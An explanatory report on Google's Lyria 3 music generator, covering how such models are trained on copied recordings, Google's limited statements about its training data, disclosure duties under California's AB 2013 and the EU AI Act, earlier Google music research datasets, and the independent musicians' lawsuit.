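# Google's Lyria 3: questions about its training data and the music industry's reaction

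## What is Lyria 3, and why does its training data matter?

Lyria 3 is a music generator made by Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. A user types a description, or uploads a photo or video, and gets a song with instruments, vocals and lyrics. Google released it on 18 February 2026 inside Gemini, its AI assistant. The model learned to make music from existing recordings, and Google has not said which ones. In March 2026 a group of independent musicians sued the company over the use of their songs.

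### The product and its versions

At launch every track lasted 30 seconds. Google's launch announcement, *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026), suggested "a comical R&B slow jam" about a sock looking for its match, and said the aim was to have fun rather than make a masterpiece. The software wrote lyrics from the user's prompt and added cover art. The first release was a beta for adults, in eight languages. The audience was large. Two weeks earlier, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai had put the Gemini app's monthly users at more than 750 million.

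Google also added Lyria 3 to Dream Track, a YouTube tool that makes soundtracks for Shorts, the site's short videos. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* introduced Dream Track and the original Lyria on 16 November 2023. At that time, a small group of creators could pick from a list of artists who had agreed to take part, including Charli XCX, John Legend and Sia, and receive 30 seconds of music in an AI version of the chosen artist's voice. Lyria 3 instead generates original vocals that don't use an artist's likeness, according to *Google just launched Lyria 3*, a trade-press report by Music Business Worldwide. A singer who hears one of these voices cannot easily tell whose recordings were used to create it.

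Lyria 2 came between the two, on 24 April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) presented it as part of a set of experimental tools for professional musicians, so it had fairly few users at first. The 2026 releases were available much more widely. On 24 February, six days after the Gemini launch, Roman's *ProducerAI* (2026) announced that the start-up ProducerAI was joining Google Labs, the company's home for experimental products. ProducerAI, once called Riffusion, lets people build and revise whole songs by chatting with an AI, and it was already running on a preview of Lyria 3. Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform* reported the deal as an acquisition. Google renamed the tool Google Flow Music in April, according to 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’*.

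Lyria 3 Pro followed on 25 March, raising the limit to three minutes and letting users request sections such as verses, choruses and bridges (Google Workspace, *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro*, 2026). Google also opened the model to outside developers and to businesses that need music in bulk, for games or video platforms. It launched Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music on 29 July (Google, 2026) and brought it to Gemini users worldwide on 4 September (Google, *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini*, 2026). Google's music models had gone from 30-second clips to full-length songs in a little over six months.

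They arrive in a crowded market. On the streaming service Deezer, fully AI-made tracks account for more than half of new uploads, about 90,000 a day, but only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, according to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*. Record companies have sued two of the best-known generators, Suno and Udio, over their training, and have since settled some of the lawsuits and signed licences.

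### How a music generator learns

Google DeepMind's model card, *Lyria 3* (2026), is a short document on the model's design, data, tests and limits. According to the card, the model uses a method called latent diffusion, and Google trained it on audio paired with text captions "at different levels of detail", after removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality. The card gives almost no further technical detail, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains the general technique, and *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from the company Stability AI, in enough detail to trace how it processes a recording. The numbers below come from *Stable Audio 3*. Lyria 3's will differ, though any latent diffusion model has to go through roughly the same stages.

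The developer first gathers a large collection of audio files on its own machines and cleans it. Each recording then needs a caption, such as "slow soul ballad, female voice, organ", so the model can later connect a user's words with sounds. Few recordings come with one, so developers often have language models write the captions, and some open caption collections consist of rewritten album reviews by experts, as Modrzejewski and colleagues report.

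The next step is compression. Stereo sound at CD quality consists of 44,100 measurements a second in each of two channels, far more than a generator can comfortably handle, so a separate network called an autoencoder shortens it. Its encoder turns the waveform into a compact series of numbers, the "latent" in latent diffusion, and its decoder turns those numbers back into sound. The encoder in Stable Audio 3 cuts the waveform into patches of 256 measurements and condenses every 16 patches into one step, which covers a little under a tenth of a second and is described by 256 numbers. This shrinks a 30-second song from about 2.6 million measurements to some 83,000 numbers, or 1/32 as many. Some detail is lost, but the developers train the decoder to rebuild the recording as faithfully as it can, so the latent is in practice a compressed version of the song, somewhat like an MP3 that only this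 decoder can play.

The generator itself learns by removing noise. The training program takes the latent of a real recording, blends it with random numbers, and adjusts the network until it gets better at undoing the damage. In the variant that Evans and colleagues use, the blend is

noisy version = (1 − t) × music + t × noise

where t runs from 0 (pure music) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy version, the value of t and the caption, and has to output the difference, noise minus music. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8, the random number is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The network receives 0.2, and the correct output is −1.2. Multiplying that output by t and subtracting the result from 0.2 gives 0.8 again, the number from the original recording. Training consists of repeating this across the whole collection, at every level of noise, and nudging the network's internal settings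 (its parameters) each time so as to reduce the squared error. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, but Modrzejewski and colleagues treat the two variants as one family.

The program thus scores every attempt by comparing it with the recording. When t is small, much of the song is still audible in the noisy version, and the network only has to clean it up. When t is close to 1, almost nothing is left, so to predict well the network has to rely on the caption and on patterns learned from other songs, such as how a soul ballad tends to move or where a chorus usually comes in. Learning these patterns enables the network to make new music.

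To make a song, the program starts with pure noise and the user's prompt, then removes a little noise at a time. The basic version of Stable Audio 3 does this in 50 to 100 steps. The decoder then converts the result into sound. The program doesn't look up any recordings at this stage, but people dispute whether its parameters can still store a song closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

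Most of the copying takes place long before anyone types a prompt. Someone has to copy each recording into the training collection, and the encoder then makes a compressed version. Evans and colleagues encoded their recordings in advance and used the encoded versions in every later stage of the generator's training, in effect keeping a second, compressed library. The computer also loads these versions into working memory repeatedly during training. Google has not described its own process at this level, but no latent diffusion model can learn from a recording that nobody has copied and encoded. That copying raises a legal question because copyright law gives owners control over the making of copies. Each copy therefore needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception, even if the finished model never produces anything that resembles the song.

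### Two copyrights, and the permission to use them

A recorded song usually has at least two owners, because one copyright covers the composition (the music and lyrics) and another covers the sound recording of a particular performance. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and kept the rights to the composition, while Whitney Houston's 1992 recording came out on Arista, now a Sony label. Anyone who copies Houston's recording also copies Parton's song, and needs a legal basis for copying both.

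Songwriters generally have a music publisher manage their compositions, and often give it a share of the ownership. Performers signed to a record company have traditionally given it the rights in their recordings in return for an advance and royalties. Musicians who release their own work often hold the copyrights in both the composition and the recording. They pay a distributor to deliver their tracks to streaming services, but the distributor does not normally take ownership.

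The two rights also differ in what they cover. In the United States, the copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so a newly made imitation does not infringe it, however close the resemblance. The copyright in a composition also covers new performances of the same melody or words. Record companies therefore have particular reason to object to the copies made for training, since a generator that produces convincing sound-alikes may never infringe the recording right through its output.

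Permission normally takes the form of a licence, in which a rights holder allows someone to use a work in stated ways, often for a stated time and price. A licence to stream a song does not automatically allow its use in training a model; that depends on the wording. Some licences are negotiated contracts, which are usually confidential. Others are standard terms that a person accepts by clicking a button, as everyone who uploads to YouTube does. Creative Commons licences are also standard terms, but the owner uses them to offer the work to the public. Evans and colleagues state that Stable Audio 3 was trained on licensed and Creative Commons material, so a developer can evidently disclose the general basis of its training without publishing every title. But Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that commercial agreements in this field do not by themselves show where all of a model's data came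 from, or that the musicians consented and received fair pay. A deal with a record company may not include the song's publisher, and a separate contract determines how much of the money reaches the performer.

Google's position is unusual because it already stores an enormous amount of music. YouTube hosts official releases, live performances, covers and songs that fans have uploaded without permission. It manages the unauthorized uploads with a system called Content ID. Rights holders supply reference files and ownership details, and YouTube makes a digital fingerprint of each file to compare with new uploads. When the system finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its viewing figures. Only owners with substantial catalogues get direct access to Content ID, and smaller musicians commonly take part through a distributor.

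Few companies are better equipped than Google to connect a recording with its owner. But Content ID detects when a known recording or melody reappears in an upload. It cannot show that a generator learned from a song unless the output repeats a recognisable part of it. A musician who supplies a reference file for matching has also not clearly agreed to its use in training, since that depends on the contract.

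Google said in *Lyria 3 Pro*, its announcement of the longer version, that it had used material it has "a right to use" under its terms of service, partner agreements and applicable law. These grounds have different consequences for the people who made the music. A record company with a negotiated agreement could have set conditions and a price. A musician whose only contract with YouTube is the terms of service may have accepted them years before Lyria existed, with no prospect of a fee for training. Where a legal exception applies, Google needs no consent and owes no payment. Whose music did Google use, on which grounds, and who was paid?

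## What has Google said about the training data, and what must it disclose?

Google has named three legal grounds for using the material that trained Lyria 3. It has not named the recordings or their owners, or said whether it paid anyone. Its public account consists of one sentence about rights, repeated in several announcements since March 2026, and a section of the model card with fewer than 70 words on the data. A California law in force since January requires developers, including those of music generators, to publish much more. The European Union has a similar rule, though it may not apply to Lyria.

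### From "mindful" to "a right to use"

The launch post of 18 February covered the training data in half a sentence, in which product managers Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" while training the model. This could mean that Google used music covered by its agreements, or that it excluded that music because the agreements forbade training on it. They did not claim that Google had permission to train on any music.

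When a journalist from the trade magazine Billboard asked Google about the training, a representative first gave the "mindful" answer, according to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself*. When pushed, the representative said that Google had trained Lyria only on music that it and YouTube have "a right to use" under "our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable ...". Music Business Worldwide's launch coverage used almost the same wording to explain what it understood "mindful" to mean. Google's own post still had the vaguer wording at that point.

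Google published the fuller wording itself five weeks later, when it announced Lyria 3 Pro on 25 March. It wrote that it had built the model responsibly, from "materials that YouTube and Google has a right to use", and gave the same three grounds. Unlike the launch post, which said Google had kept partner agreements in mind, the announcement cites them as a source of its right to use the material. Google wrote "materials" where MusicRadar had "music", and it did not write "only". These differences matter little, since most readers will take the sentence to cover the whole collection, but anyone who quotes Google as promising that it used nothing else is relying on a paraphrase of a spokesperson.

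The rest of that paragraph in the March post is about the model's output, with Google writing that Lyria does not mimic artists and that filters check new tracks against existing content. At launch, Yawili and Hamed Torres had conceded that this approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that may violate their rights. Neither post offers a way to find out whether a song was in the training data.

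Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, has since repeated the sentence under a heading that begins "Commercial safety". A games studio that wants a soundtrack from Lyria has reason to care about the legal position, but Google gives it the same three grounds as everyone else and names no contracts or catalogues to support them. The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* reported that Google would not share more details about the data.

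The sentence next appeared on 6 May, in an announcement for musicians. *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (Forsgren, 2026) applied it to Lyria 3 Pro, the model that then powered Flow Music. Believe is a music distribution and artist development company that owns TuneCore, a service for people who release their own music. Under the partnership, Believe offers Flow Music to its artists, and a selected group meets Google's product team every week to give feedback. Forsgren did not write that Believe had supplied recordings for training or that its artists had been paid for such use. Although Believe is a Google partner, the announcement gives no reason to count this deal among the "partner agreements" in the training statement.

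### Did Google say that Lyria 3.5 used only licensed music?

Google said less about training when it announced Lyria 3.5. The 29 July announcement omitted both how Google had trained the model and the earlier language about copyright, as Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* pointed out. The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections* reported that Google did not immediately respond to a question about the training data. When Google added the model to the Gemini app on 4 September, it wrote about more expressive vocals, templates and birthday songs, but again did not mention training.

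Two days later, Le Fil IA's French-language article *Google intègre la génération de musique par IA dans Gemini* (2026) made a much stronger claim. It reported that Google had explicitly said it trained the model only on licensed content. If true, this would be Google's most important statement about Lyria's data, because it would rule out copying justified only by a legal exception.

Google's own texts, including the two announcements, do not support Le Fil IA's report. Google DeepMind's product page, *Lyria 3.5*, mentions filtering and labelling datasets, but only to reduce harmful content and lyrics. Google's page for developers, *Lyria 3.5* (2026), lists file formats and input limits but has no entry for training data. Le Fil IA credits the information to an article in The Decoder, which had failed to get an answer in July. AI agents write Le Fil IA's items, a second model checks them,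 and the site publishes them without a human reading them first. Google may have told The Decoder something in September that it has not put in writing elsewhere, but one machine-written summary is poor evidence for that.

A simpler explanation is that a person or program shortened "a right to use" to "licensed". The same thing seems to have happened with the earlier model, Lyria 3. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the widely read AI newsletter The Batch, said that Google had licensed Lyria 3's training data, which goes further than Google's own statement.

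Google's model card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", so its description of captions and filtering should also apply to Lyria 3.5. But Google last updated the card in March, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out. Google may have added a large catalogue to the training data, or removed one, between those dates without revising the card.

### What the three grounds leave open

Google's statement about the training data gives a legal conclusion without the facts behind it. Google could have said that it paid certain companies for certain catalogues under contracts signed in a given year, and outsiders could have checked at least some of that. "A right to use" is a conclusion Google's lawyers draw from such facts, and a musician's lawyers could draw the opposite conclusion from the same ones.

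Google may well believe it has a right to train on songs that record companies licensed for a fee, songs that independent singers uploaded to YouTube without such a fee, and songs that it copied from public websites in reliance on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Since Google lists all three grounds, each presumably covers some of the training data, but it hasn't said how much. Its statement is consistent with most of the music coming from negotiated deals or most of it coming from ordinary uploads.

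The unlicensed case is plausible. In a policy paper of 25 June, Google argued that training on publicly available web data should remain fair use, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper*. The policy paper presents paid agreements as appropriate for specialised or non-public content. It deals with AI in general, so it does not establish that Google trained Lyria on music from the open web, but it does show that Google can count copying without permission or payment as allowed under "applicable law".

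Google's reference to "our terms of service" has become clearer since the independent musicians sued. In June, Google asked the court to dismiss their case. Its lead argument, as Music Business Worldwide reported, is that the musicians gave YouTube and its "Affiliates" a worldwide, royalty-free licence when they uploaded their recordings. Google also told the court that the case rests on an "unsupported hypothesis that Google trained on their specific works". Google's argument that it had permission is not an admission that it used these musicians' songs, because a defendant can ask for dismissal on the basis that the claim would fail even if the alleged facts were true.

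Google's view is that every song a musician uploads to YouTube comes with a licence, so it could describe a model trained only on those uploads as trained on "licensed" music. Most readers of Le Fil IA's claim would picture a paid deal negotiated with a record company. Even if Google did use the word in September, the musicians would still need to know which kind of licence it meant.

The word "materials" also does not distinguish between recordings and compositions. Google did not say which country's law it thinks applies, although copyright exceptions vary by country.

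Google's statement still commits the company to having a legal basis for using the material, and rights holders can hold it to that. Google has also acknowledged that one such basis is its contract with nearly everyone who uploads music to YouTube, so a musician with songs on the site has some reason, though no proof, to suspect that those songs are in the training data. Because the statement is a legal conclusion, a court could find it wrong without any new facts about the data. If a court decided that YouTube's terms do not cover AI training, Google would have lacked that basis all along and would need another one for the same songs.

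### What the model card contains

A model card is the natural place for such facts, but the data section of the Lyria 3 card contains little beyond the captioned audio and the filtering already mentioned. Google DeepMind adds that the quality filtering was partly meant to improve "training data reliability and compliance", but does not specify whether this means compliance with copyright law, privacy rules, Google's contracts, its own safety policies or something else. The passage on the computer chips used for training runs to more than 110 words, well over one and a half times the length of the data section.

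The most obvious omission is the source of the audio. The card includes no reference to YouTube, a record company, a music library or the open web. It also omits the number of songs or hours of audio, so readers cannot tell whether Google used a modest licensed catalogue or a large part of all recorded music. The card has no information about licences or payments. It also has none about opt-outs, so a musician who objects cannot tell whether Google would have excluded their songs on request, or will exclude them from the next version.

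The model card also doesn't explain how Lyria produces lyrics, an omission that matters to music publishers. It lists lyrics among the model's outputs, but its data section mentions only audio and captions. Lyria may have learned to write lyrics from the singing in its recordings or from a separate collection of lyrics, or a language model such as Gemini may write them. Each possibility would involve different training material.

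The card also mentions stages of training that its data section does not describe. After the main training, Google DeepMind used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", in which people or another program rate the model's output and the developer adjusts the model to improve its ratings. Fine-tuning often uses a smaller and better set of examples than the main training. For music, these could be commissioned or licensed professional recordings, but the card doesn't identify them.

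Google gave a fuller account of the training data for Magenta RealTime, an open model in the Lyria family, so it can evidently disclose more than it did in the Lyria 3 model card.

### What California requires

California law requires some of this disclosure. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) became law on 28 September 2024, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, and its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the operative text, which requires a developer to post documentation about its training data on its website before making a generative AI system available to Californians, whether free or paid.

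The law covers music generators. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce synthetic audio, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026). It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal bodies, but Lyria fits none of these exemptions. The law also counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, so the duty to disclose extends to the later stages that the model card does not describe.

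A developer must post documentation again before each substantial modification. Davis+Gilbert says this includes a new version, or retraining that materially changes how well the system works. Google advertised clear improvements with Lyria 3, Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5, so on an ordinary reading of the law it had to post documentation before each release. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), pointed out that the law also covers systems released since 1 January 2022, so earlier public versions of Lyria may fall under it too.

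The documentation must include a twelve-item "high-level summary" of the datasets. The table compares these items with what Google has published in its announcements and Lyria 3's model card.

| Item required by AB 2013 | What Google's card and announcements contain |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | No names |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | No explanation |
| Number of data points, in ranges if need be | No figure |
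| Types of data points or labels | Audio with text captions |
| Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent | No direct answer, though the reference to partner agreements implies that some is |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | "Partner agreements" and terms of service, with no indication of what each covers |
| Whether they include personal information | No answer |
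| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No answer |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Removal of duplicates, safety filtering and quality filtering |
| Period of collection | No dates |
| Date of first use in development | No date |
| Any use of synthetic data | No answer |

Google has answered two of the twelve items in these texts, and parts of two more. The gaps don't prove a breach, because Google never presented the card or the posts as its AB 2013 documentation and may have met the duty with a separate document. Davis+Gilbert reported on 23 January that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published the required material by 1 January, "with varying degrees of detail", but did not describe what Google's contained. Goodwin (2026) described OpenAI's as a short summary whose title cites the section of the Civil Code.

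Four web searches found no copy of Google's document on a Google site, so it is unclear whether the document names Lyria. It may still exist, and Davis+Gilbert's report is a reason to think it does. But a document posted by 1 January came out more than six weeks before Lyria 3. Unless it described the model in advance, Google would have had to update it or add another by 18 February. A document covering only the training data for Gemini's text models would not be enough, because a separate model makes the music.

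Developers face little pressure to comply with the act. Davis+Gilbert notes that it sets no penalty and no specific means of enforcement. Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before the act's requirements took effect, arguing that the law is unconstitutional. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their disclosures instead of suing.

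Even a complete disclosure might disappoint musicians. Google would have to state whether it had "purchased or licensed" its datasets, but it could count ordinary YouTube uploads as licensed, as it has argued in court. The law does not require Google to disclose the price of a licence, the share that reached performers, or anything about opt-outs. The most useful disclosure would probably be the sources or owners of the datasets. If Google had to name YouTube or Universal Music, the public would learn something it can now only guess from the training statement. Naming YouTube alone would still not show which of the site's songs Google had used.

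### What the European Union requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this summary as covering the types of data and whether any of it is protected by copyright. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

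The EU duty applies only to "general-purpose" models, meaning those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In California, it is enough that a system generates audio. Lyria writes lyrics, sings in several languages, works in genres from bossa nova to reggaeton and can take an image as its starting point. These could be seen as distinct tasks or, since everything it produces is music, just as naturally as one task done in many styles. In its statements on Lyria 3, Google does not say how it classifies the model. The EU duty may therefore apply to Lyria, but this is much less certain than in California.

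Lyria's presence in the Gemini app does not settle whether Article 53 covers it, because the article applies to models rather than apps. Gemini's language models are far more general than Lyria, and a summary of their training content would not have to describe the recordings used to train a separate music model. Google may have published an Article 53 summary that names Lyria, but this has not been checked.

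Article 50 of the same Act does apply to Lyria's output. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. PPC Land, a marketing news site, considers that SynthID, the inaudible watermark in every Lyria track, meets this requirement. The watermark identifies a track as Google's but carries no information about the songs the model learned from, so Google can comply with Article 50 without disclosing anything about its training data.

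Shen and colleagues doubt that summaries can do what their supporters hope, in California or in Europe. They say the two laws mostly demand descriptions of a dataset rather than access to it, and outsiders can hardly verify those descriptions. Nobody can tell from a model's output whether its developer had consent for the data or reported payments accurately, and the people best placed to notice a false statement are those who supplied the material. A record company, for example, can compare a disclosure with its own contracts, while an independent musician who never negotiated with Google has much less to compare it with.

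Such a musician usually just wants to know whether their song is in the training data. Shen and colleagues call the ability to get a yes or no answer "membership access". It is harder to provide than it sounds, because a collection may hold only part of a work, or something that overlaps with it, such as a live version, a remaster or a fan's video with the track playing in the background. But Google already uses Content ID to check new YouTube uploads, and it could presumably run something similar over its training collection, though neither AB 2013 nor Article 53 requires it to.

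## What do Google's earlier research and press reports suggest about the data?

Before Google sold a music generator, its researchers published papers that gave the size of their training collections. By early 2023 they had trained models on hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded music. Some of it came from online videos, and the papers mention no licence for most of it. A year later Billboard reported that Google had trained the first Lyria on major-label recordings before it approached the labels. But Google has also trained music generators on stock music, and none of these accounts describes Lyria 3.

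### The research collections of 2022 and 2023

*MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that matches music with words but cannot make music. One of its two networks turns ten seconds of audio into a list of 128 numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. The training program takes several thousand recordings at a time, each paired with text, and adjusts the networks so that a recording's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of the other texts. After training, the numbers for a phrase such as "Latin workout" are close to those for recordings that suit it, so the model is useful for tagging songs or searching a music library.

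The researchers started with 50 million "internet music videos". They cut a 30-second clip from each soundtrack, beginning half a minute in, and ran a music detector to throw out any clip that was less than half music. About 44 million clips were left, which the paper gives as nearly 370,000 hours. The sum is easy to check:

44,000,000 × 30 seconds = 1.32 billion seconds, or about 367,000 hours

Played end to end, the clips would last almost 42 years.

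The researchers collected text from the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and from the titles of 171 million playlists linked to the videos. The short labels, which could include the names of the artist, song and album, averaged about 30 per video after filtering. Google therefore had names, however unreliable, for much of the music in the collection.

The researchers don't name the website. YouTube is the obvious candidate, since Google owns it and its videos come with all of these kinds of text. The researchers also tested the model on "a proprietary collection" of 7,000 playlists compiled by experts, so they evidently had access to a music service's internal data. They wrote nothing about asking or paying the musicians, and the only licence they mentioned covers the paper itself.

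*MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023), which followed five months later, generates music and uses the finished MuLan model to handle the user's words. During training, MusicLM receives MuLan's numbers for a recording and learns to predict the recording, first as a rough outline of melody and rhythm and then as detailed sound. When someone types a description, the program uses MuLan's numbers for the text instead, which works because MuLan gives matching music and text similar numbers. MusicLM could therefore be trained on recordings without captions, so the shortage of captioned music no longer limited how much audio Google could use.

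Agostinelli and colleagues named the source of the data for two supporting components, which they trained on the Free Music Archive, a public collection of Creative Commons tracks. For the main collection they gave only the size: five million clips and 280,000 hours. They did not say where the music came from or whether anyone had agreed to its use. The average length of a clip offers a hint:

280,000 hours × 3,600 ÷ 5,000,000 = about 202 seconds, or 3 minutes 22 seconds

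This is about as long as a pop song, so the collection probably consisted largely of whole tracks. The researchers also built a version that could follow a hummed tune, for which they paired different recordings of the same piece, "such as covers, instrumentals, or vocals". People mostly record covers of songs that are already known, so at least this part of the data is unlikely to have come from a library of anonymous background music.

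The paper acknowledges a risk of "misappropriation of creative content", reports a test for memorisation, and ends by saying that the researchers had no plans to release the model. But Google opened it to the public on 10 May 2023 through an experimental site called AI Test Kitchen. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for the independent musicians suing Google, treats this sequence as evidence that Google knew of the legal risk. The same passage of the paper also raises bias and cultural appropriation, so the researchers may have been as concerned about ethics or the model's output as about copyright in the training data.

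*Noise2Music* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2023), released in February 2023, describes a third Google collection. It consists of about 6.8 million audio files, with six 30-second clips taken from each, for a total of about 340,000 hours. The paper's introduction puts the captioned audio at roughly 150,000 hours, so the total is uncertain. Again, the paper describes the files but does not identify who supplied them.

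Noise2Music is the closest of the three to Lyria 3 in design. Both are diffusion models, whereas MusicLM predicts music one small piece at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Noise2Music and Lyria 3 also both learned from captions of varying detail. For Noise2Music, Huang, Park and colleagues had a language model describe 150,000 popular songs from their titles and artists, which yielded four million sentences. MuLan then picked the sentences that best fitted each clip. The researchers added shorter tags and any labels that came with the file, including song titles and artist names. The popular songs served only as a source of descriptions, so the paper does not establish that their recordings were in the training audio, though the labels with artist names make it more likely that the audio included commercial releases.

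### Where "44 million clips and 280,000 hours" comes from

News reports often attach a single figure to Lyria. Music Business Worldwide, covering Lyria 3.5 in July, quoted a claim in the musicians' complaint that Google had copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". If these numbers describe one dataset, they match neither paper. 44 million clips totaling 280,000 hours would average about 23 seconds each, but MuLan's clips were 30 seconds long and MusicLM's averaged more than three minutes.

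The phrase combines the number of clips in MuLan with the number of hours in MusicLM. Loevy & Loevy conflate the two collections in their opening paragraph but correctly describe them as separate three paragraphs later. The combined figure also understates the size of MuLan, whose clips total about 367,000 hours. The two collections add up to 647,000 hours, but that sum may count some songs twice, and Google has not said how much the collections overlap.

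The larger problem is treating either number as a measure of Lyria's training data. Both papers came out before Google announced the first Lyria in November 2023, and three years or more before Lyria 3. The figures show how much music Google's researchers could assemble at the time. Lyria 3's training set could be much larger, or much smaller and better chosen.

### Billboard's report on the first Lyria, and the shelving of Orca

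The best evidence about a Lyria model's training data comes from the press. On 25 January 2024, Elias Leight reported in Billboard that Google had trained its model on a large set of music, including major-label recordings. Google "then went to show it to rights holders, rather than asking permission first", he wrote in the story's opening, which RightsTech reprinted in *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024).

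Two months earlier, Google had presented Lyria alongside artists who had agreed to lend their voices to YouTube's Dream Track experiment. According to Tubefilter (2024), which summarised Billboard's report, YouTube obtained "one-off licenses" before it launched Dream Track, but Google had already trained Lyria on pop music by then, so the labels had no chance to keep their recordings out. A licence to imitate Charli XCX's voice in a 30-second clip does not cover the thousands of other singers whose recordings Google may have used to train the model.

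Leight relied on four unnamed sources. Loevy & Loevy describe them as having direct knowledge of the negotiations with record companies, so they would be well placed to know what Google showed the labels and what it asked for. But they may not have seen a list of the training recordings. Any who worked for the labels also had a reason to say that Google had taken the music first, since this would strengthen the labels' case for payment. Still, Google had a chance to dispute the story, and YouTube's statement to Billboard, as Tubefilter quotes it, did not deny it. YouTube instead promised to work with partners and to offer "monetization, controls and attribution" in future.

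In *Google was once at the vanguard of ethical AI music development*, Newton-Rex quoted Billboard's sources as saying that talks with YouTube were harder because "it had already taken what it wanted". Once a model has been trained, a label that refuses permission can no longer just withhold its catalogue, and has to persuade the developer to discard a working model and build another. Newton-Rex asked whether Google had retrained Lyria without the music of rights holders who said no, but the available reports do not include an answer.

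Newton-Rex has taken a side in this dispute. He left a senior post at Stability AI because the company regarded training on copyrighted work as fair use, and he now runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that respect musicians' rights. But he knew several members of Magenta, Google's earlier project on AI and creativity, and he recalled that in the 2010s they had used only public-domain music or datasets they had commissioned. In 2024 he also gave Google some credit for seeking licences before it made Lyria widely available, which he said other companies had not done.

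In November 2024, Hugh Langley reported in Business Insider that Google DeepMind and YouTube had built a music generator called Orca, then shelved it without releasing it to the public. According to the headline, Orca had "hit a copyright snag". Loevy & Loevy cite the article in alleging that Google dropped Orca over copyright and legal concerns and then went ahead with Lyria 3. They make this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims their clients believe but cannot yet prove from their own knowledge.

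The musicians' lawyers present Orca as a warning that Google ignored. It could equally mean that Google's lawyers can stop a product whose data they consider too risky, and that Lyria 3 was released because they judged it safer. They might have judged it safer because Google had signed new agreements or changed the training data, or because they had become more confident of winning in court. The difference matters to musicians because only the first two would involve a change in how Google obtained the music.

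### Magenta RealTime and stock music

Google has also built a capable music generator from stock music, which owners offer for use in advertisements, videos and games, normally for a fee. *Live Music Models* (Caillon, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025) introduced Magenta RealTime, which plays continuously while the user changes the instructions. Google released it with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The researchers trained it on about 190,000 hours of "primarily instrumental stock music sourced from various providers".

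In tests of instrumental music, Magenta RealTime came closer to the reference recordings than two other open models, from Stability AI and Meta, although Stability AI's model followed the text prompts more accurately. Quality also depends on more than the amount of training data. Google trained the successor, whose larger version has three times as many parameters, on only about 71,000 hours of stock music, according to Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RealTime 2* (2026).

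These descriptions omit the providers' names and the terms of the licences. Loevy & Loevy call the music licences "permissive", but neither description uses that word. Google does use permissive licences for the second model's code and parameters, which are separate from the contracts for the songs. The figure of 190,000 hours covers only the part of Magenta RealTime that generates music. The system matches text with sound using MusicCoCa, a newer relative of MuLan, and Caillon and colleagues say only that they trained it on music with "diverse textual descriptions".

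The same paper contains the one documented link between the older research and a model with the Lyria name. Lyria RealTime, a closed model related to Magenta RealTime that Google offers as an online service, uses MuLan instead of MusicCoCa. So at least one Lyria product contains a component that Google developed with clips from tens of millions of music videos. At least six of the thirteen researchers who wrote the MusicLM paper also contributed to the two RealTime models.

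The link to Lyria 3 is indirect. MuLan guides the music in Lyria RealTime, but another network produces it, and the paper does not describe what Google trained that network on. Lyria RealTime predicts pieces of sound in sequence, while Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion. Google DeepMind does not mention MuLan in the data or architecture sections of Lyria 3's model card.

The two RealTime models also give a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's training data from its lineage. Magenta, the Google project that released the open model, calls it the "open-weights cousin" of Lyria RealTime. Both use the same basic method, which works with whatever recordings the developer supplies. Google trained a relative of MusicLM on stock music in 2025, so it could also have trained Lyria 3 on a different collection from MusicLM's.

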